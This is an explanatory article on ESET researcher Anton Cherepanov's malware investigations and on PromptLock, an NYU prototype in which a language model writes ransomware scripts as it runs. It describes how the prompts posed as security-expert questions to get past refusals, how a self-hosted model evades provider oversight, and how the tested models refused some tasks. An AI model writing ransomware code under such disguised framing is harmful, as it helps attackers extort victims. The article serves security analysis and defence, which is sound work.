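# Anton Cherepanov and PromptLock, the "first AI-powered ransomware"

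## Who is Anton Cherepanov, and how does he find new malware?

On 26 August 2025, Anton Cherepanov and Peter Strýček, researchers at the Slovak security company ESET, announced they had found a program that used a language model to write its attack code. ESET named the program PromptLock and presented it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. It turned out to be a research prototype from the NYU Tandon School of Engineering.

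Ransomware is malicious software (malware) that encrypts or steals a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. A large language model, or LLM, is an AI system that produces text, including computer code, in response to written prompts. Many people use LLMs through a company's website, where the company can see their prompts and cut them off. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where its developer can't see the prompts. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, and ESET's samples contained the name of the smaller one. "AI-powered ransomware" here means ransomware that uses a model while it runs, not ordinary ransomware written with a chatbot's help.

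A proof of concept is a program built to show that something can be done, with no plan to use it for real. Malware is "in the wild" when attackers use it against real victims, although some reporters stretch the phrase to cover any sample that turns up outside a laboratory. Some samples turn up on VirusTotal, a Google-owned site where anyone can upload a file and have many antivirus engines scan it. Security companies search the uploads for malware nobody has described yet, and Cherepanov does this every working day.

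### Ukraine's power companies

Little is public about Cherepanov outside his work. ESET's author page, *Anton Cherepanov*, gives his title as senior malware researcher and lists a specialist degree in IT and 36 articles. A conference biography, InfoconDB's *Anton Cherepanov*, adds that he hunts for and analyses the most complex threats, and that his interests are reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and automating that work. Neither gives the year he joined ESET or mentions an earlier job. By September 2014 he was presenting research on the BlackEnergy malware family at the Virus Bulletin conference with his colleague Robert Lipovsky.

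BlackEnergy dates from 2007, when criminals used it to flood websites with traffic and commit banking fraud. Later versions were used for spying, much of it in Ukraine. On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power to around 250,000 Ukrainian households. In an analysis that ESET (2016) published eleven days later, Cherepanov reported that BlackEnergy had delivered a destructive component named KillDisk to electricity companies and news media. KillDisk overwrites documents and leaves a computer unable to start. The variant found at the electricity distributors also shut down two specific programs if they were running. Cherepanov could not identify the first, and the name of the second matched two different products, one of them common in industrial control. He also suggested, as speculation, what some of the attackers' labels for individual infections meant. The label "2015en" might stand for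 energy, and "2015telsmi" might contain a Russian acronym for mass media.

Some experts doubted that malware played any part in the blackout. Cherepanov and Lipovsky (2016) answered in *BlackEnergy* that the attackers had used the malware to prepare the attack and had probably cut the power by other means. In one case the attackers took over an operator's computer through Radmin, a legitimate remote-control program already on the network, and the connection times in its log fit the time of the outage. The two researchers had expected to find BlackEnergy plug-ins for industrial equipment among the files from the energy companies, but reported finding none. They also declined to join Ukrainian officials and several security companies in blaming Russia. They wrote that they could "neither confirm nor deny" the accusation and found it "somewhat disturbing" to see speculation presented as fact.

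In December 2016 Cherepanov described a new set of tools used in attacks on Ukraine's financial sector. Malpedia's *TeleBot*, an entry in the malware catalogue of the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, credits the report to him alone. He named the attackers TeleBots because their main program received commands through the messaging service Telegram. He thought they were a later form of the BlackEnergy group, because the code that installed the malware from infected Excel files matched code from 2015. The metadata of one of those Excel files contained a nickname that matched that of a person active among Russian-speaking cybercriminals. ESET (2016) noted in the same report that the match could be a coincidence, or that someone could have planted the name to mislead investigators.

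### Industroyer

On 17 December 2016, four days after the TeleBots report, part of Kyiv lost power. The outage lasted a little over an hour and cut the city's electricity consumption by about a fifth, according to *Industroyer*, a case summary from CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn. It drew much less attention than the 2015 blackout. Six months after the Kyiv outage, ESET published a white paper by Cherepanov on malware that could have caused it.

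A substation contains switches and circuit breakers that open and close on electronic command. In 2015 the attackers had worked through the operators' own computers. The new malware, which ESET called Industroyer, could send the commands itself. In *Win32/Industroyer*, Cherepanov (2017) described four components, each written for a different communication standard used in substations. The component for the oldest standard, a serial-line protocol called IEC 101, first shut down the legitimate program that normally talked to the substation device and took over the communication port so that no other program could use it. It then went through a list of numbered addresses, each for something the device controlled, and ordered every one of them off, then on, then off again. A separate launcher started the components at a preset date and time. One or two hours later, it ran a wiper that overwrote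 files and left Windows unable to boot.

Engineers had designed the equipment's protocols decades earlier for isolated networks, and a device would carry out any well-formed command, so the attackers didn't need a flaw in the equipment. They only had to teach the malware "to speak" those protocols, as Cherepanov and Lipovsky (2017) put it.

Cherepanov learned much about the attack from the files themselves. The launcher samples contained the dates 17 December 2016, the day of the outage, and 20 December 2016, which matches no outage that he mentions. Every sample of the main backdoor (the component through which the attackers issued orders from outside) routed its traffic through the same address on an internal network, which meant that its developers had built it for one specific organisation. The names that another component searched for, and the file types that the wiper destroyed, pointed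 to control products from the manufacturer ABB. One component used the label "Abdul", and Cherepanov wondered whether this was the attackers' slang for ABB. He concluded that the malware's developers knew industrial control systems very well and had probably tested their work on the same specialised equipment.

He could not say how the malware had got into the network. He called it a "very probable explanation" for the blackout, because it had the right abilities and the right date, but he did not claim to have proved that it was the cause. He and Lipovsky pointed out that it is hard to tie an attack to a piece of malware without examining the victim's systems on site. He saw no link between Industroyer's code and the BlackEnergy attacks.

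Dragos, an American industrial security company, went further. ESET had alerted it on 8 June 2017, and within days Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* confirmed that this was the malware used on the Kyiv substation. Federal Times noted the difference between ESET's "not confirmed" and the "high confidence" that Dragos expressed elsewhere in the same report. The abstract for Cherepanov and Lipovsky's October 2017 talk at Virus Bulletin, preserved in InfoconDB's *Industroyer* (2017), dropped ESET's hedge and said that the malware "was involved in" the blackout. Dragos' finding may account for the change, though conference abstracts usually leave out caveats anyway.

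The Japan Times (2017) reported that neither company knew who was behind the attack, while Ukraine blamed Russia and Moscow denied it. Lipovsky told eWEEK that nothing in the code pointed to an attacker, "Russian or otherwise".

ESET was bolder about the malware's importance. In its headline, it called Industroyer the biggest threat to industrial control systems since Stuxnet, the malware that had attacked Iran's nuclear programme. In the press release, Cherepanov called the Kyiv attack a "wake-up call" for everyone responsible for critical systems. The headline was consistent with the caution in his white paper, because the code was good evidence of what the program could do but only partial evidence of what had happened and who had done it. But more people read headlines than white papers, and someone who saw only the press release would have thought the findings were more certain than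 Cherepanov's analysis suggested.

### From NotPetya to WinRAR

Two weeks after the Industroyer paper, on 27 June 2017, malware that most people know as NotPetya spread from Ukraine to large companies around the world. Like ransomware, it encrypted data and demanded $300 in bitcoin. But the attackers had made recovering the data very unlikely, and ESET (2017) concluded that they wanted to cause damage and used the ransom demand as a disguise.

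Investigators already suspected that the outbreak had started with M.E.Doc, an accounting program in common use in Ukraine. Cherepanov showed how by going through every M.E.Doc update from 2017 and finding that at least three contained a hidden backdoor, the last of them dated 22 June, five days before the outbreak. The backdoor collected the official registration number of each organisation whose books the program kept, so the attackers could tell exactly whose network they were in. It used only M.E.Doc's own update server, both to receive commands and to send the collected data, which it hid in the routine check for new versions. One of its commands ran files exactly the way NotPetya had started on the first infected machines, which is probably the strongest piece of evidence in the analysis. Cherepanov assumed that the attackers had access to M.E.Doc's source code. ESET had not examined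 the company's server, however, and he left open how long the backdoor had been in use and what else had come through it. ESET (2017) reported that the work won the Pwnie Award for Best Backdoor, a prize that the security community gives out at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas.

In 2018 Cherepanov connected several of these cases. *GreyEnergy* (Cherepanov, 2018) argued that the BlackEnergy group had evolved into at least two subgroups after the 2015 blackout: TeleBots, which carried out sabotage in Ukraine, and the quieter GreyEnergy, which broke into industrial networks in Ukraine and Poland. The same month, he and Lipovsky presented the link that had been missing in 2017. ESET had caught TeleBots trying to install a new backdoor, Exaramel, and much of its code closely resembled that of Industroyer's main backdoor. ESET (2018) called this the first public evidence connecting Industroyer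 to TeleBots, and through TeleBots to NotPetya and BlackEnergy. The two researchers considered copied code or a deliberate false trail possible but unlikely. They defined a "group" as a cluster of technical traces, such as similar code and shared servers. ESET does not usually investigate the people behind the traces, which was one of its reasons for not naming states.

Industroyer reappeared in April 2022, when Ukraine's national cyber response team reported an attack on energy facilities with a new version, Industroyer2, and attributed it to Sandworm, another name for the BlackEnergy and TeleBots attackers. ESET published an analysis the same day. Malpedia's *Industroyer* credits that analysis to "ESET Research" without naming anyone, so there is no record of whether Cherepanov worked on it. His own articles from these years cover other subjects, including North Korean-linked attacks in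 South Korea and Mac spyware in Hong Kong. ESET's site lists no articles by him for three and a half years after January 2022.

It resumes on 11 August 2025 with an article by Cherepanov, Strýček and Damien Schaeffer about WinRAR, a popular program for compressing files. Attackers were exploiting a flaw in the program that its makers had not known about, and were spreading malware in the wild by hiding it in what looked like job applications. The announcement of PromptLock followed fifteen days later.

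### What a file can show

In an interview with ESET, Cherepanov said he found PromptLock during his daily review of malware newly uploaded to VirusTotal. He looks for samples that are novel or that antivirus products fail to detect. He did not say how many files he reviews or what software sorts them first.

Most of the evidence in Cherepanov's earlier cases came from victims of attacks. Exaramel turned up inside an organisation under attack, and ESET worked with Ukrainian investigators to stop the intrusion. The BlackEnergy files came from companies that had lost control of their networks. With a VirusTotal sample, the analyst knows only that somebody had the file and submitted it. The uploader may be a victim, another researcher, or the program's own author checking whether antivirus engines react, and the file will look the same in every case.

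The file mainly shows an analyst what the malware does, such as which other programs it stops, which files it overwrites, where it sends data and what conditions it waits for. Text inside the file also helps, though malware writers can put any text there. Other details can mislead too, and some could lead an analyst to blame an innocent company. One GreyEnergy sample carried a valid digital signature from Advantech, a Taiwanese maker of industrial equipment, and Cherepanov concluded that the attackers had probably stolen the company's certificate. Other GreyEnergy samples had false creation dates. Exaramel communicated with a server whose address imitated the name of ESET, Cherepanov's employer.

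A program's purpose is even harder to determine. NotPetya encrypted files and displayed a ransom note, but the people behind it apparently did not care about the ransom. Someone may also build a fully functional weapon to test a defence or demonstrate a danger, and its functions may be identical to those of a criminal's tool.

When malware relies on a language model, analysts can also read its prompts. PromptLock's prompts were fixed text inside the program, next to the name of the model that would answer them, so Cherepanov could see the instructions it would send to the model without running it.

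## What did Cherepanov find in August 2025, and what did ESET claim?

ESET told The Hacker News (2025) that someone in the United States uploaded PromptLock samples to VirusTotal on 25 August 2025. Cherepanov and his colleagues found them the same day. CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks* reports that he knew nothing more about their origin. ESET announced the discovery on 26 August in a six-post thread on X and an article on its research site, WeLiveSecurity, and issued a press release on 27 August.

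ESET announced this discovery faster than it had published its Industroyer white paper, which came out six months after the Kyiv outage. The NYU team didn't submit the paper describing its prototype until 28 August, so nobody at ESET could have matched the samples to that paper before the announcement.

### A program that requests its own code

In the WeLiveSecurity article, ESET (2025) listed seven files, four for Linux and three for Windows. It gave its fullest description of how they worked some months later, in its threat report for the second half of the year. ESET (2025) explained in the report that PromptLock combined a fixed program with changing scripts that were generated only when the program ran. The program was written in Go, a programming language that makes it easy to produce versions for different operating systems. It held the prompts and communicated with the server that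 ran gpt-oss-20b. The model answered the prompts with scripts in Lua, a small scripting language, and the program executed them on the victim's machine.

The scripts did the work that ransomware authors normally code into the malware in advance. They listed the files on the computer, inspected the promising ones, copied selected data to the attacker and encrypted files with the SPECK algorithm. Screenshots that ESET gave to CyberScoop also showed prompts telling the model to check whether the files the scripts found contained personal information and to write a ransom note.

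The ransom note was supposed to suit the affected files and the type of machine, which could be a personal computer, a company server or a power distribution controller. Power equipment was close to Cherepanov's earlier work, but the controller came up only as a machine the note might have to suit. ESET did not report that PromptLock could operate such equipment, as Industroyer could.

AI developers train their models to refuse requests like these. The Stack's *AI ransomware discovery not a cause for concern... yet* describes how PromptLock's author tried to get round this by presenting the ransom note as a question for a security expert. ESET wrote in its threat report that malware authors often disguise their prompts as questions from security researchers, students in hacking contests or academics.

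Language models can also write code that doesn't work, so after running a script, PromptLock sent the log back to the model with a prompt to judge whether the script had succeeded. If it had failed, the model had to correct it, and the program ran the new version. Some of the debugging that malware authors ordinarily do before an attack would therefore take place during it, without human supervision.

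ESET (2025) wrote in its press release that the AI "autonomously decides" which files to search, copy or encrypt. This is fair for individual files, but the prompts were the same every time, so the model worked out how to carry out tasks a person had already chosen. Cherepanov was more specific in the interview ESET published. He said the malware's behaviour depended on the files it found, and that it would most likely copy files out and then encrypt them, which plenty of ordinary ransomware also does.

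The Lua scripts could run on Windows, Linux and macOS, but all the samples ESET listed were Windows or Linux programs. To attack a Mac, someone would first have to produce a Mac version of the Go program and then get it past Gatekeeper, the macOS feature that checks whether Apple has approved software. Cherepanov explained this in an interview for Moonlock's *First AI-powered ransomware can breach macOS, Windows, and Linux* (2025), and added that users can override Gatekeeper and attackers sometimes evade it.

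### Signs that it was unfinished

ESET judged from the start that PromptLock was a proof of concept or a work in progress. The strongest evidence for this was probably the Bitcoin address in the prompt for the ransom note, which appeared to belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator. A criminal who used it would be asking victims to pay someone else, so the address was almost certainly a placeholder. ESET mentioned the address in its press release without drawing that conclusion, but listed it in its threat report among the reasons for its assessment.

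Another clue was a function for destroying data. In the thread and the article, ESET reported that the function did not seem to have been implemented. In the press release, the company wrote that a destructive function was "already embedded in the code" but inactive "for now". That wording suggests somebody could switch the function on, whereas an unimplemented function still has to be written. Cherepanov told Moonlock on 5 September that it did not appear to be fully implemented, which agrees with the thread. ESET later dropped the qualification in the threat report, describing PromptLock as able to decide whether to steal, encrypt or destroy data.

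Cherepanov also told CyberScoop that ESET's telemetry, the data its security products send back from customers' computers, showed no sign of attackers using the malware. This was weaker evidence than the Bitcoin address because it covered only ESET's customers, and the company had known what to look for only since 25 August.

Cherepanov told Moonlock that PromptLock also seemed to lack lateral movement (spreading from the first infected computer to others on the network) and privilege escalation (gaining administrator powers). Attackers normally do both before they encrypt anything, so that they can lock up a whole organisation's files and not just one employee's. They could have used other tools for this and then installed PromptLock, so the gap did not make the program harmless. According to an excerpt from The Register in Briefly's *Here's how ransomware crims are abusing AI tools*, Cherepanov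 said that attackers could "in theory" use it against organisations, but that for now it looked like a proof of concept.

### What "locally" meant

In the first post of its thread, ESET wrote that PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b "locally" through Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. This most naturally means that the model ran on the victim's computer. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock* read it that way and noted that typical computers lack the resources. If that reading were correct, PromptLock would have threatened very few people, because an attacker would have had to find a victim with a powerful machine already running Ollama, or move a model of several gigabytes onto the network unnoticed.

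Cherepanov told CyberScoop that none of this was necessary. The attackers could keep the model on their own server and connect the victim's network to it through a tunnel or proxy. The malware would send its request to an address inside the victim's network, and the tunnel or proxy would forward it to the attackers' server and return the script. ESET noted in its thread that this matched a known technique called "internal proxy", as Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reported.

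ESET saw PromptLock send requests on the local network and thought they were meant either for an Ollama server there or for a proxy leading to one outside. It could not tell from the samples alone which the author intended.

Cherepanov told Moonlock that by "locally" ESET meant that the attackers ran the model themselves instead of using a commercial cloud service such as those of OpenAI or Google. He said attackers would prefer this because they have full control, no provider is watching, the model does not change without warning, and its safety features are easier to bypass. ESET told The Stack that it had not been in contact with OpenAI or Ollama about the discovery. Neither company could have switched off a copy of the model on someone else's server.

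The arrangement also has drawbacks for the attacker. Somebody has to pay for a machine that can run the model, and the malware depends on a connection that defenders may notice or cut. SecurityWeek cited other security researchers who said an attack would work only on a network that had poor internal barriers or let traffic out to language models.

### From "proof of concept" to "very real"

ESET said in its thread on 26 August that it considered PromptLock a proof of concept, but that it was publishing anyway because it had a responsibility to inform the security community. In its WeLiveSecurity article, ESET added that it had not seen the malware in actual attacks. After the NYU team got in touch, ESET put an update at the top of the article on 3 September.

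The press release was more alarming than the thread and the article, mostly because of small changes. Its headline called PromptLock "the first" AI-powered ransomware, where the earlier texts had said "first known". ESET left out the statement that it had seen no attacks and wrote instead that "early variants have already surfaced" on VirusTotal, which could give the impression that the malware was spreading. The company still said twice that it considered PromptLock a proof of concept, but each time it ended the sentence by calling the threat "very real".

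In the same week, Cherepanov told The Stack that "the current implementation does not pose a serious threat". He said the same in ESET's own interview, where he said he was "thrilled but cautious" about the find.

The two statements do not strictly contradict each other. "Very real" described the threat PromptLock represented, meaning later malware of the same type, while Cherepanov was talking about the seven files. But most people don't read press releases closely enough to notice this.

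Cherepanov's analysis of Industroyer had been more cautious than ESET's headline, but some of the boldest claims about PromptLock appeared under his own name. In the press release, he said that AI had made sophisticated attacks "dramatically easier" to launch, "eliminating the need for teams of skilled developers", and that a well-configured model was now enough to create complex malware that adapts itself.

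The PromptLock samples did not support the claim that AI has removed the need for skilled people. When ESET published the quotation, it did not know who had written the program, how many people had worked on it or how skilled they were. A team of university researchers turned out to have written it, and nobody had used it to launch an attack. Its design does suggest that a model can take over some of the coding, but somebody still had to write the Go program, work out the prompts and build the procedure for correcting failed scripts. An attacker would also have to break into a network and set up a server. AI may well lower the barrier for less skilled criminals, as ESET argued more modestly in its article.

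Companies often draft quotations for their experts, so the wording may not have been Cherepanov's. But ESET repeated the comment almost word for word under his name in the threat report, months after learning where PromptLock came from. ESET (2025) announced that report on 16 December and wrote that AI-powered malware had "moved from theory to reality".

Juraj Jánošík, who directs ESET's automated systems, put the emphasis elsewhere. In a comment on the page after Cherepanov's in the threat report, he expected the direct use of AI to generate malware and scripts to "remain limited and specific". He thought the real change would come in social engineering, or tricking people, as AI made convincing fake videos, emails and advertisements cheap to produce. This is hard to reconcile with Cherepanov's "significant shift in the cyberthreat landscape", unless most of that shift is still to come.

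### Detection and predictions

Cherepanov's main technical worry was detection. Security teams look for indicators of compromise, which are traces that an attack leaves behind, such as the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. If a model writes a new script for each attack, the fingerprint of the last script won't match the next one. He told CyberScoop that this could "theoretically" complicate detection significantly "if properly implemented". The press release also includes the condition about proper implementation, but it omits "theoretically" and calls the complication severe rather than significant.

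PromptLock did not meet the condition. Its scripts varied, which made them harder to recognise, but the program that requested them stayed the same, so security software could detect and block that program before it obtained any scripts. Cherepanov made this point both to The Stack and in ESET's interview. ESET had already given the samples a detection name, Filecoder.PromptLock.A, and published their fingerprints. Criminals can alter the fixed program too, but they have long done that with ordinary malware, without needing a language model.

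ESET's interview was also unclear about what the AI had done. The interviewer referred to "the prompts used to write the malware" and asked how Cherepanov could be so certain that OpenAI's model had created it. He answered that the code contained references to the model. Those references show which model the program would call when it ran, but not who or what wrote it. When Moonlock asked whether AI had been used to develop PromptLock, he replied that ESET was "not certain that the malware itself is generated by AI".

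The distinction matters for his predictions. In ESET's interview, Cherepanov called it "almost certain" that cybercriminals would use AI to create new ransomware families. That would include a criminal who gets help from a chatbot and then releases ordinary ransomware. On 27 August, the day of ESET's press release, the AI company Anthropic reported that a criminal had already used its Claude model to develop and distribute several ransomware variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine. So this prediction was very safe, with or without the discovery of PromptLock.

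He went further when asked what PromptLock meant for the public. He said ransomware would probably become more sophisticated, spread faster and be harder to detect, and that attackers could target individuals and small businesses as well as large organisations and critical infrastructure. He recommended regular backups and greater security awareness, which were already standard advice.

He was more guarded about ransomware that depends on a model while it runs. He told Moonlock that such malware was difficult to deploy because of the models' size and the computing power they need. He thought criminals might find ways around this, though he didn't say when, and that it was "almost certain" they were exploring the area.

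## What was PromptLock, and how well did it work?

PromptLock was a prototype from a research group at the NYU Tandon School of Engineering in Brooklyn, which called it Ransomware 3.0. The group uses version 1.0 for ransomware that only encrypts files, and version 2.0 for ransomware whose operators also steal the files and threaten to publish them. In version 3.0, a language model runs the attack. Md Raz, a doctoral student, was the lead author of the group's paper, and Ramesh Karri and Farshad Khorrami were its senior authors, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*. NYU's student newspaper, Washington Square News (2025), reported that the team began in late July and finished its evaluation by the end of August. The work therefore started before OpenAI released the two models the team tested.

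### How the origin came out

ESET announced PromptLock on 26 August, and the NYU team submitted its paper on 28 August. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says ESET learned that the program was a research prototype "two days later", which would be 28 August. But ESET did not update its article until 3 September. Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) also suggests a later date, reporting that the researchers had contacted ESET "this week" and had published their paper the week before. NYU may have counted to the day the paper appeared, when ESET could have found out, rather than the day somebody told the company.

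Someone may have claimed PromptLock as their own earlier. An undated BleepingComputer story, preserved in Digitpatrox's *Experimental PromptLock ransomware uses AI to encrypt, steal data*, mentions an unnamed security researcher who claimed, after ESET's publication, that the malware was their project and had somehow leaked.

In CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, Raz said the team itself had uploaded the program to VirusTotal during final testing, and that ESET had found it without knowing where it came from. ESET's post and the news coverage then led the team to announce its project earlier than planned. The paper's date fits this account, and the hurry may also explain some unfinished details in the paper.

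In its update, ESET (2025) wrote that the paper's prototype "closely resembles" the samples from VirusTotal. The company took this to support its view that PromptLock was a proof of concept, and added that "our findings remain valid". That is true of the technical description, which the paper largely confirms. ESET also repeated that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware, but whether that is true depends more on what counts as ransomware.

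NYU treats PromptLock and Ransomware 3.0 as the same program, and there is little reason to doubt it. Both are Go programs that get Lua scripts from a gpt-oss model and encrypt files with SPECK. The NYU team also tested its prototype on much the same types of machine as those mentioned in ESET's samples. ESET may have written "closely resembles" because the uploaded files differed slightly from the version in the paper.

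### An attack in four phases

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) divides the attack into four phases. During reconnaissance, the program identifies the kind of machine it is on and lists the user's files. It then looks for leverage by picking out the files that matter most to the victim and trying to read their contents. In the launch phase, it chooses whether to copy these files out, encrypt them or destroy them, and carries out that choice. Finally, it notifies the victim with a ransom note. A person has to start the program but takes no further part. The team gave the model each task separately, so the model never saw the whole plan.

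The team expected the models to steal files from a personal computer, encrypt those on a company server and destroy those on an industrial controller. Both models chose as expected in every run but one, when the smaller model chose to steal the server's files as well as encrypt them. This was not a very demanding test of judgement, since there were only three possible actions and three types of machine.

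The prototype also started from a favourable position, because the team assumed that the attacker had already got it onto the victim's machine and that it could reach a language model from there. It was not built to spread to other computers, gain administrator powers, hide from security software or persist after a restart or an attempt to remove it. The study also left out negotiating with the victim and collecting the money. Cherepanov had told Moonlock that the samples seemed unable to spread or gain administrator powers, and the paper shows that he was right.

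These omissions are reasonable in a study of whether a model can do the middle part of an attack, but they mean that NYU Tandon was too generous in saying the prototype carried out "complete cyberattacks". Real attackers often spend much of their effort breaking into a network and moving through it, and the experiment provides no evidence about whether a model could do that.

### What happened in the tests

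The team made 30 sets of files, ten for each type of machine. Each set contained between 200 and 500 files, ten of them sensitive. The sensitive files included tax returns and password lists on the personal computer, staff records and access keys on the server, and safety settings and firmware on the controller. Raz and colleagues wrote of 30 runs in total, ten per environment, but they reported each model's success rates for each environment in steps of ten percentage points, so both models appear to have worked through all 30 sets.

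Listing the files was easy, and both models found at least 98% of them in every environment. The results for the next two phases were more mixed:

| Environment | Sensitive files identified, 20b | Sensitive files identified, 120b | Action succeeded on targeted files, 20b | Action succeeded on targeted files, 120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 78% | 83% | 86% | 91% |
| Company server | 72% | 78% | 90% | 98% |
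| Industrial controller | 38% | 48% | 93% | 100% |
| All | 63% | 69% | 90% | 96% |

The models were much worse at recognising important files on the controller. The team's explanation, which seems plausible, is that a list of passwords is obviously private, whereas a configuration file can be vital to a machine without containing anything private, and its importance may be clear only from its contents. The percentages measure only how many of the sensitive files a model found, so flagging many harmless files as well would not have lowered its score.

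The figures for the chosen action have a different denominator. They show how often the program copied, encrypted or destroyed a file on the model's list, whether or not it was one of the ten sensitive ones. Multiplying the two averages suggests, roughly, that the smaller model would have found and successfully attacked about 57% of the sensitive files, and the larger one about 66%. On the controller, the same calculation gives about 35% and 48%. That might be enough for an attacker, since losing half of one's important files is a serious loss.

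The paper's success rate for identifying targets is hard to reconcile with these measures. Raz and colleagues wrote that a run succeeded only if the model found all ten sensitive files, yet they gave the larger model a 100% success rate on the controller, where it found only 48% of them. The two figures can't both be right under that definition, so the team must have used a looser standard in practice. The file-by-file percentages are safer to use.

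### Refusals and faulty encryption

The larger model was better at choosing files but often refused to extract their contents. It completed the extraction in only 20% of runs on the personal computer, 10% on the server and 40% on the controller, while the smaller model managed 90% or more on all three machines. The refusals are encouraging for OpenAI's safety training, but they did not extend to encryption in a server run that the team described in detail. In that run, the larger model identified nine of the ten sensitive files and refused to extract their contents, but then wrote the code that encrypted all nine.

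In that run, the refusal only made the ransom note less personal. The team explained that the program didn't have the file contents it needed to personalise the note. Yet the team counted the ransom notes as successful in every run and wrote that both models consistently personalised them. Since the larger model failed to extract file contents in most of its runs, many of its notes were probably less personal than this suggests.

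The smaller model had more trouble with encryption. The team had picked the SPECK cipher partly because it is simple enough for small models to program, and the larger model always implemented it correctly. The smaller model's encryption code ran in eight cases but implemented the cipher correctly in only one. Most of the errors were small, and an attacker could adjust the decryption program to allow for them. In rare cases, though, the encryption could be weak or the files impossible to recover.

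This is a serious problem for a criminal, because victims have less reason to pay if paying often fails to get their files back. Raz and colleagues concluded that encryption needed a model as large as gpt-oss-120b. If somebody had used ESET's samples unchanged, with the smaller model, the victim's files would probably have become unreadable, but the attacker might have had to work out what the model had done wrong before restoring them. This is another reason to think Cherepanov was right that the current implementation posed no serious threat, a judgement he made without having seen the test results.

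### Stealth and cost

Cherepanov had worried that varying scripts would make such malware harder to detect. The scripts did vary in the experiment, where the team never got the same code twice, even from the same prompts on the same machine. Raz also told CyberScoop that none of the major antivirus products had detected the uploaded program, which is the kind of file Cherepanov looks for.

Raz and colleagues also argued that ransomware of this type leaves few traces while it runs. They monitored the detailed server run and saw little processor or disk activity and less than 30 kilobytes of network traffic per second. Ordinary ransomware tends to be noticeable because it reads and rewrites large amounts of data. The team attributed the difference to the model selecting only the most valuable files.

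The evidence for this is thin. It comes from one run, and a program that encrypts nine files will be quieter than one that encrypts thousands, whether a model or a person chose them. The monitoring also missed the write operations the team had expected, although the program had overwritten the files, so some of the apparent stealth may be due to limits in the measurements. The team recommended defences that don't depend on how stealthy the program is, such as watching who opens sensitive files, planting decoy files and restricting which AI services a company's computers can contact.

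A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge. The team put the cost at about $0.70 at GPT-5 prices, which assumes that a provider would fulfill the requests. The team ran the prototype only on models it could run itself, not on GPT-5, in part because commercial providers block such requests and may suspend the customer's account.

Open-source models remove even this cost, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, but attackers still have to pay for a computer to run them. Raz told CyberScoop that his team had used rented hardware and "a couple of GPUs", the specialised chips that run language models. This is still cheap by the standards of organised crime. The paper also argues that attackers could now make money from small victims who were not worth the trouble before. That may be right, but the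 calculation leaves out the cost of breaking into each victim's machine, which automating the rest of the attack doesn't remove.

### The public claims

The most widely repeated result was wrong. iTnews and Washington Square News reported that the models had correctly flagged 63 to 96% of sensitive files, depending on the type of system. That range wrongly combines the smaller model's average for identifying sensitive files (63%) with the larger model's average for carrying out the chosen action on files it had already selected (96%). The actual range for identifying sensitive files across the three types of machine was 38 to 83%.

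NYU also said that the system had carried out all four phases on "industrial control systems", in a statement that appears in Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*. The team used a Raspberry Pi, a small and inexpensive computer, as the controller and loaded it with the kinds of files one might find on industrial equipment. Deleting the right files on a real controller could certainly stop a factory, but the prototype did not send commands to any machinery. Readers who remembered Cherepanov's work on Industroyer could easily have imagined that it did.

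ESET and the NYU team disagreed about the function for destroying files. ESET wrote that it appeared "not to have been implemented in the malware yet". Raz and colleagues tested such a function on the controller and reported that it worked in 100% of the larger model's runs and 90% of the smaller one's. It is more likely that the NYU team uploaded a version in which this part was unfinished than that ESET missed it because the destructive code does not exist until the model writes it. The same is true of the encryption code, and ESET recognised that function. ESET's update did not mention the discrepancy.

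Raz told iTnews that the alarm had rested on an "erroneous belief" that the prototype was ransomware in the wild, but that it showed such systems were "sophisticated enough to deceive security experts". But ESET had called PromptLock a proof of concept from the first day. ESET did not know that academics had written it, but that doesn't show the program was sophisticated, because ESET would not have known who wrote a crude, unsigned program either. Raz's claim would apply better to readers of ESET's more alarming press release.

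### The unlabelled upload

Raz told CyberScoop that his team had withheld many of its materials, including scripts and records of the program's behaviour, for fear that attackers would use them. The paper's statement on responsible disclosure makes the stronger claim that "no usable ransomware samples were released".

By then, the samples that ESET found were already on VirusTotal. Whether this contradicts the statement depends on the word "usable". In its announcement, as Slashdot quoted it, NYU described the prototype as "non-functional outside of the contained lab environment". The program could do nothing without a model to answer its requests, so the files may have had no way to reach one from outside the lab. NYU did not identify the obstacle in its statement. If it was a missing connection, that would be a weaker safeguard than missing code, because the team had designed the prototype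 to work with different models and servers.

In the same disclosure statement, the team says it never deployed its generated artifacts "beyond controlled test environments". That phrase may refer only to the scripts that the models wrote, and uploading a file for scanning isn't the same as attacking someone with it. But a site that security companies search every day is not a controlled environment, and the team doesn't mention the upload in the statement.

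If the team wanted to know whether antivirus products would react, it had a sensible reason to use VirusTotal. But it did not clearly mark the files as academic work, as iTnews reported after the researchers got in touch. Analysts then spent time on a threat that did not exist in the form they feared, and ESET issued a press release about it. Raz told CyberScoop that the upload had been "a stroke of luck" and that it was "pretty good" that people had begun discussing defences. He also acknowledged that the coverage spread so widely because the program "was presented as in the wild".

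Defenders did benefit, since ESET published the files' fingerprints and people paid attention to a type of attack that the team considered a real danger. They could have had both benefits without the confusion if the team had told security companies about the prototype first. Even a note inside the program giving the laboratory's name and a contact address would have helped. Cherepanov could not have assumed the note was true, but he could have checked with NYU before ESET announced anything.

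## Was it the first AI-powered ransomware, and has the warning held up?

The press covered PromptLock in the days after ESET's announcement and again after the NYU team explained where the program had come from. Some of the early stories suggested that criminals were using PromptLock, and some of the later ones suggested that ESET had thought they were.

### Two waves of coverage

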